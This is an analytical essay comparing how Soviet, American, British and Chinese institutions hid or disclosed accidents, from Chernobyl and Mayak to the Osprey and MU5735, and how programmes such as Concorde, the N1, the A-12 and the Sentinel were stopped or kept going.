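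The danger depended on how many rods the operators had already pulled out. They tracked this with the operating reactivity margin, which is roughly the braking effect of the rods still in the core, counted in standard rods. Soviet researchers later calculated that with a margin of about 30 rods, the emergency system braked the reaction hard, while with 15 it braked only weakly for the first six seconds. With 7, it accelerated the reaction for the first eight seconds.

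The first warning was an accident on 30 November 1975 at the Leningrad plant, the first with RBMK reactors, which destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. The operators had let the margin fall well below 15 rods. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in the channel, but experts in the nuclear ministry, which had designed the reactor, were soon discussing other causes. In 1976 the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, wanted an additional, faster emergency system to counter the effect of steam, but this was added only after Chernobyl. The 1991 commission concluded from papers from the time that the ministry's experts knew the design was at fault, and that nobody told the people running the other RBMK plants.

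The authorities added a rule after the Leningrad accident, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If the margin fell below 26 rods, staff needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut the reactor down. Staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought the rule existed to keep the power even across the core. They did not know that breaking it could cause the emergency shutdown system to increase the reactor's power.

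The second warning came in November and December 1983, when engineers starting up new reactors at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl measured the surge that the graphite caused. The Chernobyl reactor was unit 4, which later exploded. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that the effect was extremely dangerous and that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the rods and, until then, limiting how many the operators could fully withdraw.

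This time the chief design engineer did inform every RBMK plant, in February 1984, that he intended to let operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods. The limit never entered the operating rules, and he never changed the rods. The commission found that even this limit would have allowed a margin of only three to five rods, far below the existing minimum. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

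The Chernobyl accident began on the night of 25 April 1986, when staff at unit 4 were testing whether a turbine that was spinning down could briefly power the cooling pumps. The reactor's power fell much too far, and the operators raised it again by pulling out control rods. This left a reactivity margin equivalent to about eight rods. The operators could not easily have known this, because the computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce the figure. At 1:23:40 a.m. an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and three seconds later the alarms for excess power went off. The reactor exploded within seconds.

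Some doubt remains about what started the surge. One Soviet design institute calculated that the rods could not have destroyed the fuel without some other disturbance, and the IAEA group said the cause was not known for certain. The group still thought the operators had acted badly, especially by changing the test on the spot, but said it was "reprehensible" that the fault had remained uncorrected for so long after engineers found it.

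Secrecy explains the failure to act after 1975, when the ministry kept the true cause to itself. In 1984 the warning reached the plants, but nobody acted, because no one outside the design organisations could force them to fix the rods. The regulator had been a division of the nuclear ministry until that year, and the 1991 commission did not consider it independent even afterwards. Plant staff had little reason to press the matter, because bonuses and penalties favoured output over safety whenever the two conflicted, much as they had in Stalin's arms factories.

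After the explosion, Soviet officials again concealed the reactor's design faults. On 1 May 1986 V. P. Volkov, a reliability specialist at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to its director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, blaming the accident on the control rods and the core design. Eight days later he wrote to the country's leaders. In June, Aleksandrov, whose institute had helped to create the reactor, chaired the two meetings at which a scientific council blamed the accident on staff error. In August, Soviet scientists told the IAEA in Vienna that the cause was "an extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the staff.

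The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported that the Soviet delegation's written report acknowledged the reactor's dangerous response to steam. The delegation's report omitted the effect of the control rods. Western analysts then found that steam alone could not easily account for the surge and worked out the rod effect for themselves. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect in 1987, although they had begun correcting it in their other reactors within weeks of the accident.

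### Mayak and the Nedelin disaster

Chernobyl became public because Swedish monitors detected the fallout two days later. The Soviet Union had managed to hide earlier disasters for decades.

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plutonium plant in the Urals, after its cooling system failed. The radioactive cloud contaminated thousands of square kilometres. The authorities evacuated about 10,000 people over the next two years without telling them why, and a local newspaper attributed the glow in the sky to the northern lights. In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, mentioned the disaster in a magazine article, and the head of the British atomic energy authority dismissed the story as rubbish. The CIA had collected reports of the explosion years earlier but had not published them. The Soviet government acknowledged the explosion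 in June 1989.

The Nedelin disaster happened at the Baikonur launch site on 24 October 1960. Engineers were repairing a new intercontinental missile, the R-16, while it stood fully fuelled on the pad. Their commander, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, wanted it launched before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November, and sat nearby to hurry them along. The second-stage engine fired by accident and ignited the fuel below it. Estimates of the number killed, including Nedelin, range from 74 to 126. The government announced that he had died in a plane crash. A Soviet magazine published the true story in 1989.

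When a government hides an accident, people abroad also lose the chance to learn from it. In March 1961 a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died after a fire in a test chamber filled with oxygen-rich air. The Soviet press did not report it until 1986. In January 1967 three American astronauts died in a fire in their Apollo capsule, which was filled with pure oxygen. News of Bondarenko's death probably would not have saved them, since American researchers had already had oxygen fires of their own. The Soviet government was still lying about accidents in 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat.

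### Windscale and the American bomb plants

Military nuclear programmes in Britain and the United States were more open about accidents that the public could see, but very secretive about the rest. If state direction were the cause of such concealment, they should have been much more open.

Eleven days after the Mayak explosion, on 10 October 1957, workers at Windscale in north-west England found uranium burning in a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, a public body, told the press the next day. Within days the government banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. Sir William Penney, who had led the development of the British bomb, finished an inquiry before the end of the month. He faulted the staff's judgement, but also the instruments and the organisation that had put them in that position.

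The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, refused to publish Penney's report. He was trying to persuade the Americans to share nuclear secrets again and feared that the report would give Congress a reason to refuse. In November he published a summary that stressed the operators' errors. The full report came out in January 1988 under the thirty-year rule for government files. Soviet officials later gave the International Atomic Energy Agency a similarly selective account of Chernobyl, but no comparable rule would have required them to correct it.

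In the United States, the Pentagon published summaries in 1981 of 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Some, such as the 1968 crash at Thule, were already famous. Others were new to the public, and some of the summaries left out important facts. In 1965, an attack aircraft carrying a hydrogen bomb rolled off the carrier USS Ticonderoga. According to the summary, this happened more than 500 miles from land. In 1989 it emerged that the ship had been about 80 miles from a Japanese island, which mattered a great deal in Japan because the country bans nuclear weapons from its territory.

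In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The air force announced the crash and said there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. In 2013 the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained a 1969 memo in which an engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. The physicist Ralph Lapp had made a similar claim in print in the 1960s, without official confirmation. Schlosser's documents also listed at least 700 "significant" accidents and incidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1968. Many must have been minor, so the gap between 700 and the official count of 32 partly reflects a looser definition.

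The factories that made the weapons were secretive too. The Department of Energy owned them, hired private companies to run them and judged their safety itself, because the civilian nuclear regulator had no authority over them. The Hanford plant in Washington state deliberately released a cloud of radioactive iodine in December 1949, probably to help the military learn how to detect Soviet plutonium production. Nobody told the people living downwind until 1986. In the autumn of 1988, Congress learned of about 30 serious reactor incidents at the Savannah River plant in South Carolina, some of them 31 years old. DuPont, the chemical company that ran the plant, had reported the incidents to the department's local office, but the information had not reached Washington or the public.

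Chernobyl helped end this arrangement. Like the Chernobyl reactor, one of Hanford's reactors used graphite and lacked a full containment building. After the disaster, a National Academies panel studied the weapons reactors and called for outside oversight. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board can inspect the plants and publish recommendations, to which the energy secretary must reply in public, but it cannot fine anyone or close a plant.

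| Accident | Who was responsible | What the public heard at the time | When the rest came out | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak explosion, 1957 | Soviet ministry | Nothing | 1989 | 31 |
| Windscale fire, 1957 | British public authority | The fire and a summary of its causes | 1988 | 30 |
| Savannah River incidents, from 1957 | US government and DuPont | Nothing | 1988 | Up to 31 |
| Nedelin disaster, 1960 | Soviet military | A false story | 1989 | 28 |
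| Goldsboro crash, 1961 | US Air Force | The crash, but not how near the bomb came to exploding | 2013 | 52 |

These cases are well known because someone hid them, so they cannot show which country concealed the larger share of its accidents. No one knows how many Soviet accidents are still secret. The cases do show that the Western governments kept facts about their weapons secret for as long as the Soviet government did, and that DuPont's private ownership made no visible difference.

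The governments differed in what they could hide and in how the truth eventually emerged. Macmillan could not have moved 10,000 people from their homes without newspapers asking why. The American and British disclosures came through Congress, requests under the Freedom of Information Act and routine rules on old files, without a change in the system of government. The Soviet Union made its admissions only once it had a leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted more openness.

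### How airlines and nuclear companies learned to share bad news

Private firms outside the weapons business have also failed to pass on warnings. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and was not damaged. In February 1978 an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, wrote a memo urging his managers to send operators clear instructions. The company had still sent none in March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake in another of its reactors.

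This closely resembles the story of the RBMK rods. In both cases a designer knew of a fault, but the news did not change what operators did. The two countries differed more in how soon they made this public. A presidential commission traced the memo and published the story within seven months of the accident, while the Soviet public waited five years after Chernobyl for an official commission to lay out what the designers had known. The IAEA's director general wrote that the lessons of the American accident had "not been acted upon in the USSR".

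American nuclear companies responded to the Three Mile Island accident by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979. It sends teams of experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant, collects reports of faults and circulates them to every operator. The companies had a selfish reason to join, because another meltdown anywhere in the country might have closed all of their plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other". The institute shows its ratings of each plant to other companies' chief executives, and the industry's insurer uses them to set premiums, but the public does not see them. Confidentiality makes managers more candid with their peers, but outsiders have to trust that the peers are strict.

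On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their own airline, which warned its pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The FAA, the aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme the following year, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In April 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names before publishing reports in a database that anyone can search. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days, unless the case involves a crime or an accident.

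Reporting to NASA's system is voluntary, so a rise in reports may reflect more danger or only a greater willingness to report. Nobody is required to act on the reports, and some pilots had described unexpected dives in the Boeing 737 MAX before its second fatal crash. The system does address the weakness that hurt the Soviet plants in 1975, because a pilot at one airline can read about a near miss at another without permission from either company's managers.

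Competition alone did not produce either arrangement. The airlines needed two government agencies, and the nuclear companies acted after a disaster, with a federal regulator overseeing them. But both arrangements depended on sending bad news to a recipient that had no interest in concealing it, and the Soviet system had no such recipient.

### The Osprey's gearbox

American military aviation is far more open than the bomb plants were, but warnings still don't always reach the people who need them. The V-22 Osprey, built by Bell and Boeing and flown by the Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy, takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. An Air Force Osprey crashed off Japan in November 2023, killing all eight people aboard, and the military grounded the fleet for more than three months.

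*Osprey Aircraft* (Moldafsky, 2026) reports to Congress on a review of the aircraft's record by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. Investigators of the Japan crash found that the office managing the Osprey programme never gave the services the results of its earlier studies of risks in the rotor gearbox, so they could not adjust their training and guidance. The three services also held no joint conference from 2020 to 2025 on how to fly the aircraft and handle emergencies.

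Serious accidents, meaning those that killed or badly injured someone, destroyed an aircraft or did at least $600,000 of damage, became more frequent:

| Service | Serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2015–2022 | Same, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps | 8.6 | 13.9 |
| Air Force | 50.6 | 88.7 |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 are based on only 18 accidents, so chance may account for some of the rise. The Navy, which began using its Ospreys in 2021, had had no accidents. But the programme office had left known risks unresolved for a median of about nine years. Crews and mechanics told auditors that maintenance teams were overstretched and new pilots were qualifying too quickly. The office had decided those complaints were outside its remit because each service manages its own staff.

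The navy's aviation command, which oversees the programme, ordered its own review in September 2023 and released the findings on 12 December 2025, four days after the GAO's full report appeared. According to NAVAIR (2025), the Osprey was still airworthy "under established controls" and the services were carrying out 32 recommendations. The command is responsible for keeping the aircraft flying, so its verdict deserves less weight than the auditors'. The two reviews do not contradict each other, however, because an aircraft can be safe enough to fly while the people flying it lack information that would make it safer.

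The gearbox findings circulated less widely than the chief designer's 1984 letter, which reached the plants. In this case, however, the crash investigators recorded the lapse, and auditors from outside the Pentagon described it publicly about two years after the crash. The Defense Department accepted all five of the auditors' recommendations, though that does not guarantee it will carry them out. Lawsuits might have brought out the same facts, but they are of limited use here because the Supreme Court has barred service members since 1950 from suing the government over injuries that arise from their service.

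### Death quotas and mine disasters in China

In 2004 China's central government gave each province an annual ceiling on accidental deaths in several categories. Exceeding a ceiling damaged officials' chances of promotion, so they had a strong incentive to keep the figures low. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang examined the deaths that provinces then reported. If the reports were accurate, about as many provinces should have finished slightly above their ceilings as slightly below. Instead, reported deaths clustered just below the ceilings and dropped off sharply above them, which suggests that officials adjusted the numbers.

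Some of the improvement may have been real. Provinces that passed the incentives down to city officials reported larger falls in deaths, but the incentives also gave those officials a reason to hide deaths. As with the Soviet plan, the government got the number it asked for but could not be sure whether it was accurate.

Mining was the most sensitive industry. In 2007 China produced a little over twice as much coal as the United States, but 3,598 people died in Chinese mines, compared with 34 in American mines. A regulation that took effect that June required mines to report accidents within an hour and required the State Council, China's cabinet, to investigate any that killed 30 or more people. Officials connected with a disaster could lose their posts.

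Chen, Egorov and colleagues (2019), in *News Content in Government-Controlled Media*, studied how newspapers covered disasters of that size. The paper is a preliminary draft, so its numbers may change. Because a mine can employ more than ten thousand people, and its neighbours will hear of an explosion whatever the newspapers print, the researchers asked how much attention the newspapers gave it. They collected 31,249 articles from 684 regional newspapers and compared party newspapers with "independent" ones. Party newspapers answer directly to the Communist Party, and government offices subscribe to them. "Independent" newspapers also belong to the state, but they have more editorial freedom and depend on individual readers and advertising for income.

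For each accident they compared papers in the same province with papers elsewhere, allowing for how much each paper usually wrote. They then asked whether the extra local coverage depended on who owned the mine. These are the multiples for articles in the first week, worked out from their regression results for accidents from 2007 to 2016:

| Newspaper | Local coverage of an accident at a privately owned mine | Local coverage of an accident at a state-owned mine |
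|---|---|---|
| Party | 3.2 times that of papers elsewhere | 1.6 times |
| Independent | 2.1 times | 1.8 times |

Party papers increased their coverage of a local disaster twice as much when the mine was private as when it was state-owned. Measured in words, coverage was multiplied by 6.0 for private mines and 2.3 for state mines. The gap was wide for articles mentioning victims' families. Party papers showed no such gap before 2007, when disasters were less dangerous to officials' careers, and independent papers showed no clear difference. Both kinds of paper printed fewer local articles naming national leaders or the Party when the mine belonged to the state.

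In Chen and colleagues' view, party editors cannot hide a disaster at a state mine, so they distract readers with disasters at private ones. Newspapers did not differ on basic facts such as the date and death toll, which would have been hard to falsify when an official report had been published.

The main results rest on just 25 or so accidents. The contrast between the two kinds of newspaper is only suggestive, because a first-week difference that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven. "Private" also covers mines that belong to county and town governments, so the study compares central and provincial owners with everyone else. It cannot detect accidents that never reached the official lists. Small accidents are easiest to hide, and a threshold of 30 deaths gives officials a reason to report a toll just below it.

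Even so, the study separates reporting to the government from reporting to the public, which are hard to tell apart in the Soviet cases. After 2007 the Chinese government wanted to hear about mine disasters quickly, and its rules pushed information about them up to higher authorities. Editors managed how much the public thought about the disasters and whom it blamed. A government can therefore have good accident reporting for its own use and still inform the public poorly.

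### The unpublished China Eastern inquiry

On 21 March 2022, a Boeing 737 operated by state-owned China Eastern dived from cruising height into a hillside in southern China, killing all 132 people aboard. The authorities announced the crash that day and issued a preliminary report on time, but their last update came in March 2024, according to Aviation Today (2026). International rules call for a final report within a year if possible, and otherwise for a progress statement on each anniversary.

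After a fatal plane crash in China in 2022, the country's aviation regulator complained that speculation about it had "gravely misled the public", according to ThePrint. In May 2022 American officials told the Wall Street Journal that someone had probably crashed the plane on purpose. China has since cited national security as its reason for not publishing the final report. Flight recorder data show that someone cut off the fuel to both engines at 29,000 feet, according to Bloomberg's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Deliberate Fuel Cutoff* (2026). No authority has officially established the cause.

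Fliegerfaust's blog post *China Eastern MU5735* describes how the flight's recorder data became public through the US Freedom of Information Act. An anonymous Chinese citizen filed a request in January 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which had a copy of the data, sent back a 33-page report on 29 April.

State ownership may give the Chinese government an extra reason for silence, since an accident that embarrasses the airline also embarrasses the government. Other countries also withhold reports. The International Air Transport Association, which represents the world's airlines, complained in 2026 that many final reports go unpublished, and reminded its members that they have to file them. In China the airline, the regulator and the investigators all answer to the same leadership, and no court or legislature can make that leadership explain how a domestic passenger flight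 involves national security. If someone did cut off the fuel deliberately, airlines everywhere needed to know, because it affects how they screen pilots and whether they ever leave one alone in the cockpit.

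## Stopping a programme already under way

Officials who learn that a programme is failing or dangerous still have to stop it, and how hard that is may depend on who started it. Matthew Evangelista's *Innovation and the Arms Race* compares how the United States and the Soviet Union began developing new nuclear weapons, drawing on declassified intelligence reports, weapons designers' memoirs and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's taped reminiscences.

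### Weapons from below and from above

Evangelista found that American weapons usually started "from the bottom". A researcher in a laboratory or company, or a military officer, had an idea, won over colleagues, and worked with them to promote it to the armed services and Congress, often by pointing to a foreign threat. National leaders approved it late, after it had gained many supporters. Soviet weapons came "from the top". Officials discouraged new ideas, so designers did little beyond preparatory studies until the leaders saw what the Americans had built and ordered a rush to match it. Evangelista also thought Soviet industry, which mostly mass-produced simple designs, was poorly suited to inventing new weapons.

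If he is right, the Soviet system made it easier not to start a weapons programme, because a Soviet leader could prevent a weapon by not ordering it, whereas an American president had to notice each proposal and refuse it over its backers' objections.

Stopping a programme is harder to predict. By the time an American programme wins approval, it has supporters in a laboratory, a military service, several companies and the districts where people will build it. But it also needs new money from Congress every year, so its opponents can try to cancel it each time. Only the leader could cancel a Soviet programme, and if he had ordered it himself, he would have to admit a mistake. But if he or a successor turned against it, the work could end at once. A programme meant to match a foreign weapon should also lose its purpose when that weapon disappears.

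Counting cancellations is misleading when one country rejects more of its bad ideas before starting a programme. Suppose the United States and the Soviet Union each have 100 ideas for weapons, of which 20 are worth building. The Americans start 60, discover the problems as they go and cancel 40. Soviet leaders start 25 and cancel 5. Both countries end up with 20 weapons, but the Americans would look much better at stopping programmes because they cancelled 67 percent of theirs and the Soviets 20 percent.

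Evangelista's pattern has exceptions. Sergei Korolev, the chief Soviet rocket designer, lobbied his superiors for years to launch a satellite, and in October 1957 he launched one before the United States did.

Governments also stop programmes for different reasons, and a government that is good at stopping for one reason may be bad at stopping for another. It may cancel a project because it costs too much or does not work. Regulators may suspend a working technology until they are satisfied that it is safe. The hardest decision is to give up a weapon permanently because it is too dangerous, even though a rival could still build it.

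### Three supersonic airliners

In the early 1960s the United States, the Soviet Union, and a British-French partnership each set out to build a supersonic airliner. According to Boudreaux, Boeing "realized the project was not economically feasible" and cancelled the American airliner in 1971 after five years of work, while Britain and France continued with Concorde for 14 years despite mounting losses.

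The American supersonic airliner was mainly a government project. President Kennedy announced it in June 1963, and the government offered to pay 75 percent of the development costs. When the manufacturers balked at paying the rest, the government raised its share to 90 percent. The FAA, the aviation regulator, ran the programme and chose Boeing to build the aircraft. Boeing's first design, with wings that swung back in flight, was too heavy, and the company had to start again.

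Boeing, President Nixon and the airlines that had reserved 122 of the supersonic aircraft all wanted the programme to continue. Its opponents included campaigners against sonic booms and prominent economists, among them Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 to end funding, and the Senate agreed by 51 to 46. Six members switching sides would have reversed the House vote. Boeing stopped work because it had lost its main source of funding.

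The market influenced the outcome in other ways. Boeing's refusal to risk much of its own money was an early sign that the aircraft would not be profitable. When the House voted in May to revive the project, Boeing warned that restarting it would cost at least another $500 million, and the Senate rejected the revival. Investors and customers made the project look weak, but Congress, which controlled the money and did not run the programme, ended it.

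Britain's new Labour government wanted to cancel Concorde in October 1964, but the 1962 treaty with France had no exit clause. British negotiators had insisted on leaving one out because they feared the French would withdraw. Government lawyers warned that France could sue for heavy damages, and ministers gave up within three months. The programme's cost was first estimated at about £160 million, and the two governments eventually spent more than £1 billion.

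Pan Am and TWA, two of the largest American airlines, dropped their options to buy Concorde in January 1973. Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned, flew it regularly. Concorde is better evidence for Boudreaux's argument than the Boeing story, because customers had rejected the aircraft and the governments could ignore them.

The Soviet supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, fits Evangelista's account. The government ordered it in July 1963, less than a year after the Concorde treaty, and it first flew two months before Concorde. In 1973 one crashed at the Paris air show, killing 14 people. Aeroflot, the state airline, began flying passengers between Moscow and Alma-Ata in November 1977 and stopped in June 1978, days after a newer version crashed on a test flight. It had made 55 passenger flights.

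The Soviet government ended the Tu-144's passenger flights after seven months, while Concorde carried passengers for 27 years. None of the governments behind the two aircraft had to satisfy shareholders. The Soviet government may have found it easier to withdraw because it had no treaty partner, faced little public debate at home and had a worse aircraft. Even so, it had spent 14 years getting the Tu-144 into passenger service, and it did not formally end the programme until 1983.

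### The N1 rocket and the A-12

In August 1964, three years after Kennedy had set the same goal for Americans, Soviet leaders committed themselves to landing a cosmonaut on the Moon. Korolev's N1 rocket had 30 engines in its first stage. To save time and money, his engineers never fired the whole stage on a test stand, so they could only learn how the engines behaved together by launching the rocket. All four launches failed between February 1969 and November 1972. In July 1969, 17 days before Americans walked on the Moon, one fell back onto its launch pad and wrecked it.

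The American Moon landing removed much of the N1's purpose, yet the work continued for almost five more years. In May 1974 the leadership dismissed Vasily Mishin, who had taken over after Korolev's death, and replaced him with Valentin Glushko, an engine designer who had quarrelled with Korolev over the N1's fuel. Glushko suspended the programme immediately, although Mishin's team had two more rockets almost ready and expected the next launch to go better. The government formally ended the N1 in 1976 and ordered a Soviet counterpart to the American Space Shuttle. The Soviet shuttle flew once, without a crew, in 1988.

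Glushko did not have to defend his decision in public, because the government did not admit to a Moon programme until 1989. But Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau had built the engines, ignored an order to destroy them and kept dozens in a warehouse. An American company bought some in the 1990s.

The Pentagon ended the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for the navy's carriers, almost as abruptly. McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics had agreed in 1988 to develop it under a contract with a price ceiling of about $4.8 billion. In April 1990 the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, assured Congress that the aircraft was on track. Within weeks the contractors told the navy that they would be late and exceed the ceiling. A navy inquiry found that the programme's managers had played down the bad news. Secrecy made this easier because few officials outside the programme could see its records.

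Cheney refused to ask Congress for a rescue and cancelled the A-12 in January 1991. The navy had paid about $2.7 billion and received no aircraft. The navy then said that the contractors had broken the contract and demanded $1.35 billion back. The contractors sued, arguing that the government had withheld what it had learned about stealth in earlier secret projects.

The government argued that a court could not examine that claim without exposing military secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that neither side could recover money from the other if secrecy prevented a fair trial. The companies settled in January 2014, 23 years after the cancellation, in a deal worth about $400 million. Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, gave the navy three electronic warfare jets, and General Dynamics gave it credit towards a destroyer.

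A Soviet design bureau could not have sued its ministry. The prospect of a lawsuit might make American officials more reluctant to cancel a contract, but it did not deter Cheney, and the court case did not save the aircraft. The false reassurance he had received was a more serious obstacle, and Soviet ministers often received the same from their factories.

### Making a programme end unless someone defends it

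Congress passed a law about cost overruns in 1982. *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (Schwartz and O'Connor, 2016) traces the law to overruns on the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile system. Its sponsors, Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Dave McCurdy, wanted the Pentagon to report such overruns, hoping that embarrassment would make officials ask whether the weapon was still worth buying. Senator John Tower compared this reporting to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks".

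The rule uses the cost per unit. The broader of its two measures adds up the cost of development, production and construction and divides it by the number of weapons. The Pentagon then compares the result with the current estimate and with the original one. These are the thresholds in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*:

| Breach | Rise over the current estimate | Rise over the original estimate | Consequence |
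|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% | The Pentagon reports to Congress |
| Critical | 25% | 50% | The defence secretary ends the programme or certifies it |

Congress added the comparison with the original estimate in 2006, because the Pentagon could avoid a breach by revising its estimate upwards and measuring from there. In 2009 it made termination the default after a critical breach. To save a programme, the secretary must certify five things to Congress, usually within 60 days of a cost report:

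- The programme is essential to national security.
- No cheaper alternative would meet the military requirement.
- The Pentagon's cost assessment office considers the new estimate reasonable.
- The programme matters more than the ones that will lose money to pay for it.
- Its managers can control its costs.

The Pentagon cannot commit money to major contracts for the weapon without a certificate. Even if one is issued, the secretary must restructure the programme and withdraw its latest formal approval, which the programme must then obtain again.

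Programmes that are not in trouble sometimes breach a cost threshold. The air force planned to buy 24,000 of one type of small bomb and then cut the order to 12,600. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the development cost was spread over about half as many bombs, so the full cost per bomb rose by 17 percent. DVIDS, a military news service, reports that the Apache helicopter breached a threshold because the army added new aircraft to a plan for refurbishing old ones.

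Managers can also avoid a breach. The Marine Corps reportedly cut an order for new AH-1Z attack helicopters from 105 to 58, and its programme manager said the aim was to avoid a critical breach. Until December 2024 the reporting rules did not cover the most secret programmes, where outsiders are least able to notice an overrun. Congress then told the Pentagon to extend the rules to secret programmes that had reached full development.

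Few programmes end this way. Schwartz and O'Connor count 37 breaches from 2007 to 2015. POGO's *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from a watchdog group, notes that only four led to termination under the law and calls the process a "box-checking exercise". Only the 24 critical breaches could trigger termination, and one in six of those did.

The law may also deter managers from letting cost growth reach a threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) reports an average of 2.4 breaches a year in the decade from 2012, down from about 5.7 in the 13 years from 1997. Better estimates and fewer new programmes could explain the fall equally well, and Schwartz and O'Connor found few analysts who credited the law.

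The armed services also cancel weapons without any breach. Defense News' *US Army spent billions on a new helicopter* (2024) describes the army's repeated failure to replace its small scout helicopter. The army cancelled the Comanche in 2004, another replacement in 2008 and a third in 2024, usually after spending a great deal. The Comanche cost $9 billion and produced two prototypes. Stopping was probably easier because the army still had other aircraft for scouting, the older Kiowa Warrior helicopter in 2004 and 2008 and Apaches paired with drones in 2024.

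### Why the Pentagon kept the Sentinel

Northrop Grumman is developing the Sentinel intercontinental missile to replace the Minuteman III, which has stood in American silos for about 50 years. In January 2024 the air force told Congress that the programme's cost had risen enough to count as a critical breach. In July the Department of Defense put the cost at $140.9 billion, 81 percent more than its September 2020 estimate of about $78 billion. A rise of 25 percent, to about $97 billion, would have been enough for a critical breach. Most of the increase came from silos, launch centres and the work of converting them.

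William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of weapons buying, led the review and certified all five points. *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review* (Liang, 2024) describes the alternatives LaPlante's staff considered, including keeping the Minuteman until 2070, putting missiles on trucks, and adapting the navy's Trident missile for use on land. The reviewers rejected the main options because they cost more or failed to meet the military requirement. Officials said the Trident would save little and would expose missiles at sea and on land to the same fault. Without the changes LaPlante ordered, the Sentinel would have cost $160 billion.

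The military requirement largely determined the result. Any alternative had to do the job the Pentagon had already set, so the review did not consider whether the United States needed as many land-based missiles. Representative John Garamendi, a leading opponent of the Sentinel, complained about this. The Pentagon also never published a report of its six-month review, so outsiders could not check the comparison. LaPlante was responsible both for judging whether the programme should survive and for approving its next stage.

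The Pentagon had a serious argument for continuing. The Minuteman is ageing, Russia and China are modernising their forces, and cancelling its replacement, the Sentinel, could have left a gap. But delays have weakened that argument. The Sentinel's first flight has slipped about four years, to March 2028, and GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) warns that the air force may have to keep the Minuteman until 2050 anyway. Garamendi and Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the air force to price keeping it until 2030, 2040 or 2050, but the review did not do so.

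The Sentinel's design is still changing. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reported in October that the air force might need new land for its silos. In September, new cost figures were not ready, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. Even so, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026) reported on 5 December that an official expected the programme to regain its lost approval soon.

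POGO wants Congress to vote on whether the Pentagon can continue a programme after a critical breach. This would take the final decision away from the department that wants the weapon, but Congress might still approve most programmes because its members want the jobs they provide.

### Halts for safety

None of the five points in the certificate concerns safety. Regulators usually order safety halts, and China has sometimes done so faster than the United States.

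The second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The next morning China's aviation regulator ordered its airlines to stop flying the aircraft by 6 p.m., because both crashes had happened soon after take-off and looked similar. Chinese airlines had about 96, more than any other country's. On 12 March the FAA said it saw no basis for grounding the aircraft. President Trump grounded it the next day, after Canada had, and the FAA cited new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage.

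China's regulator was right to ground the Boeing 737 MAX early, but it had less to lose by doing so than the FAA. The FAA had certified the plane as safe, and Boeing was one of America's biggest exporters. China was in a trade war with the United States, and a Chinese state company was developing a rival airliner. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 and Europe's regulator in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023. Safety alone probably does not explain the extra two years.

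A better test is whether the Chinese government will stop its own projects. In July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Workers buried part of the wreckage, and people posted furious messages on Chinese social media. The next month the State Council, China's cabinet, suspended approvals of new railway projects and ordered trains to run more slowly. The railway ministry, which both ran the trains and regulated them, could not overrule it. In this case the leadership acted against a powerful state body, but it did so after the public had learned of the disaster.

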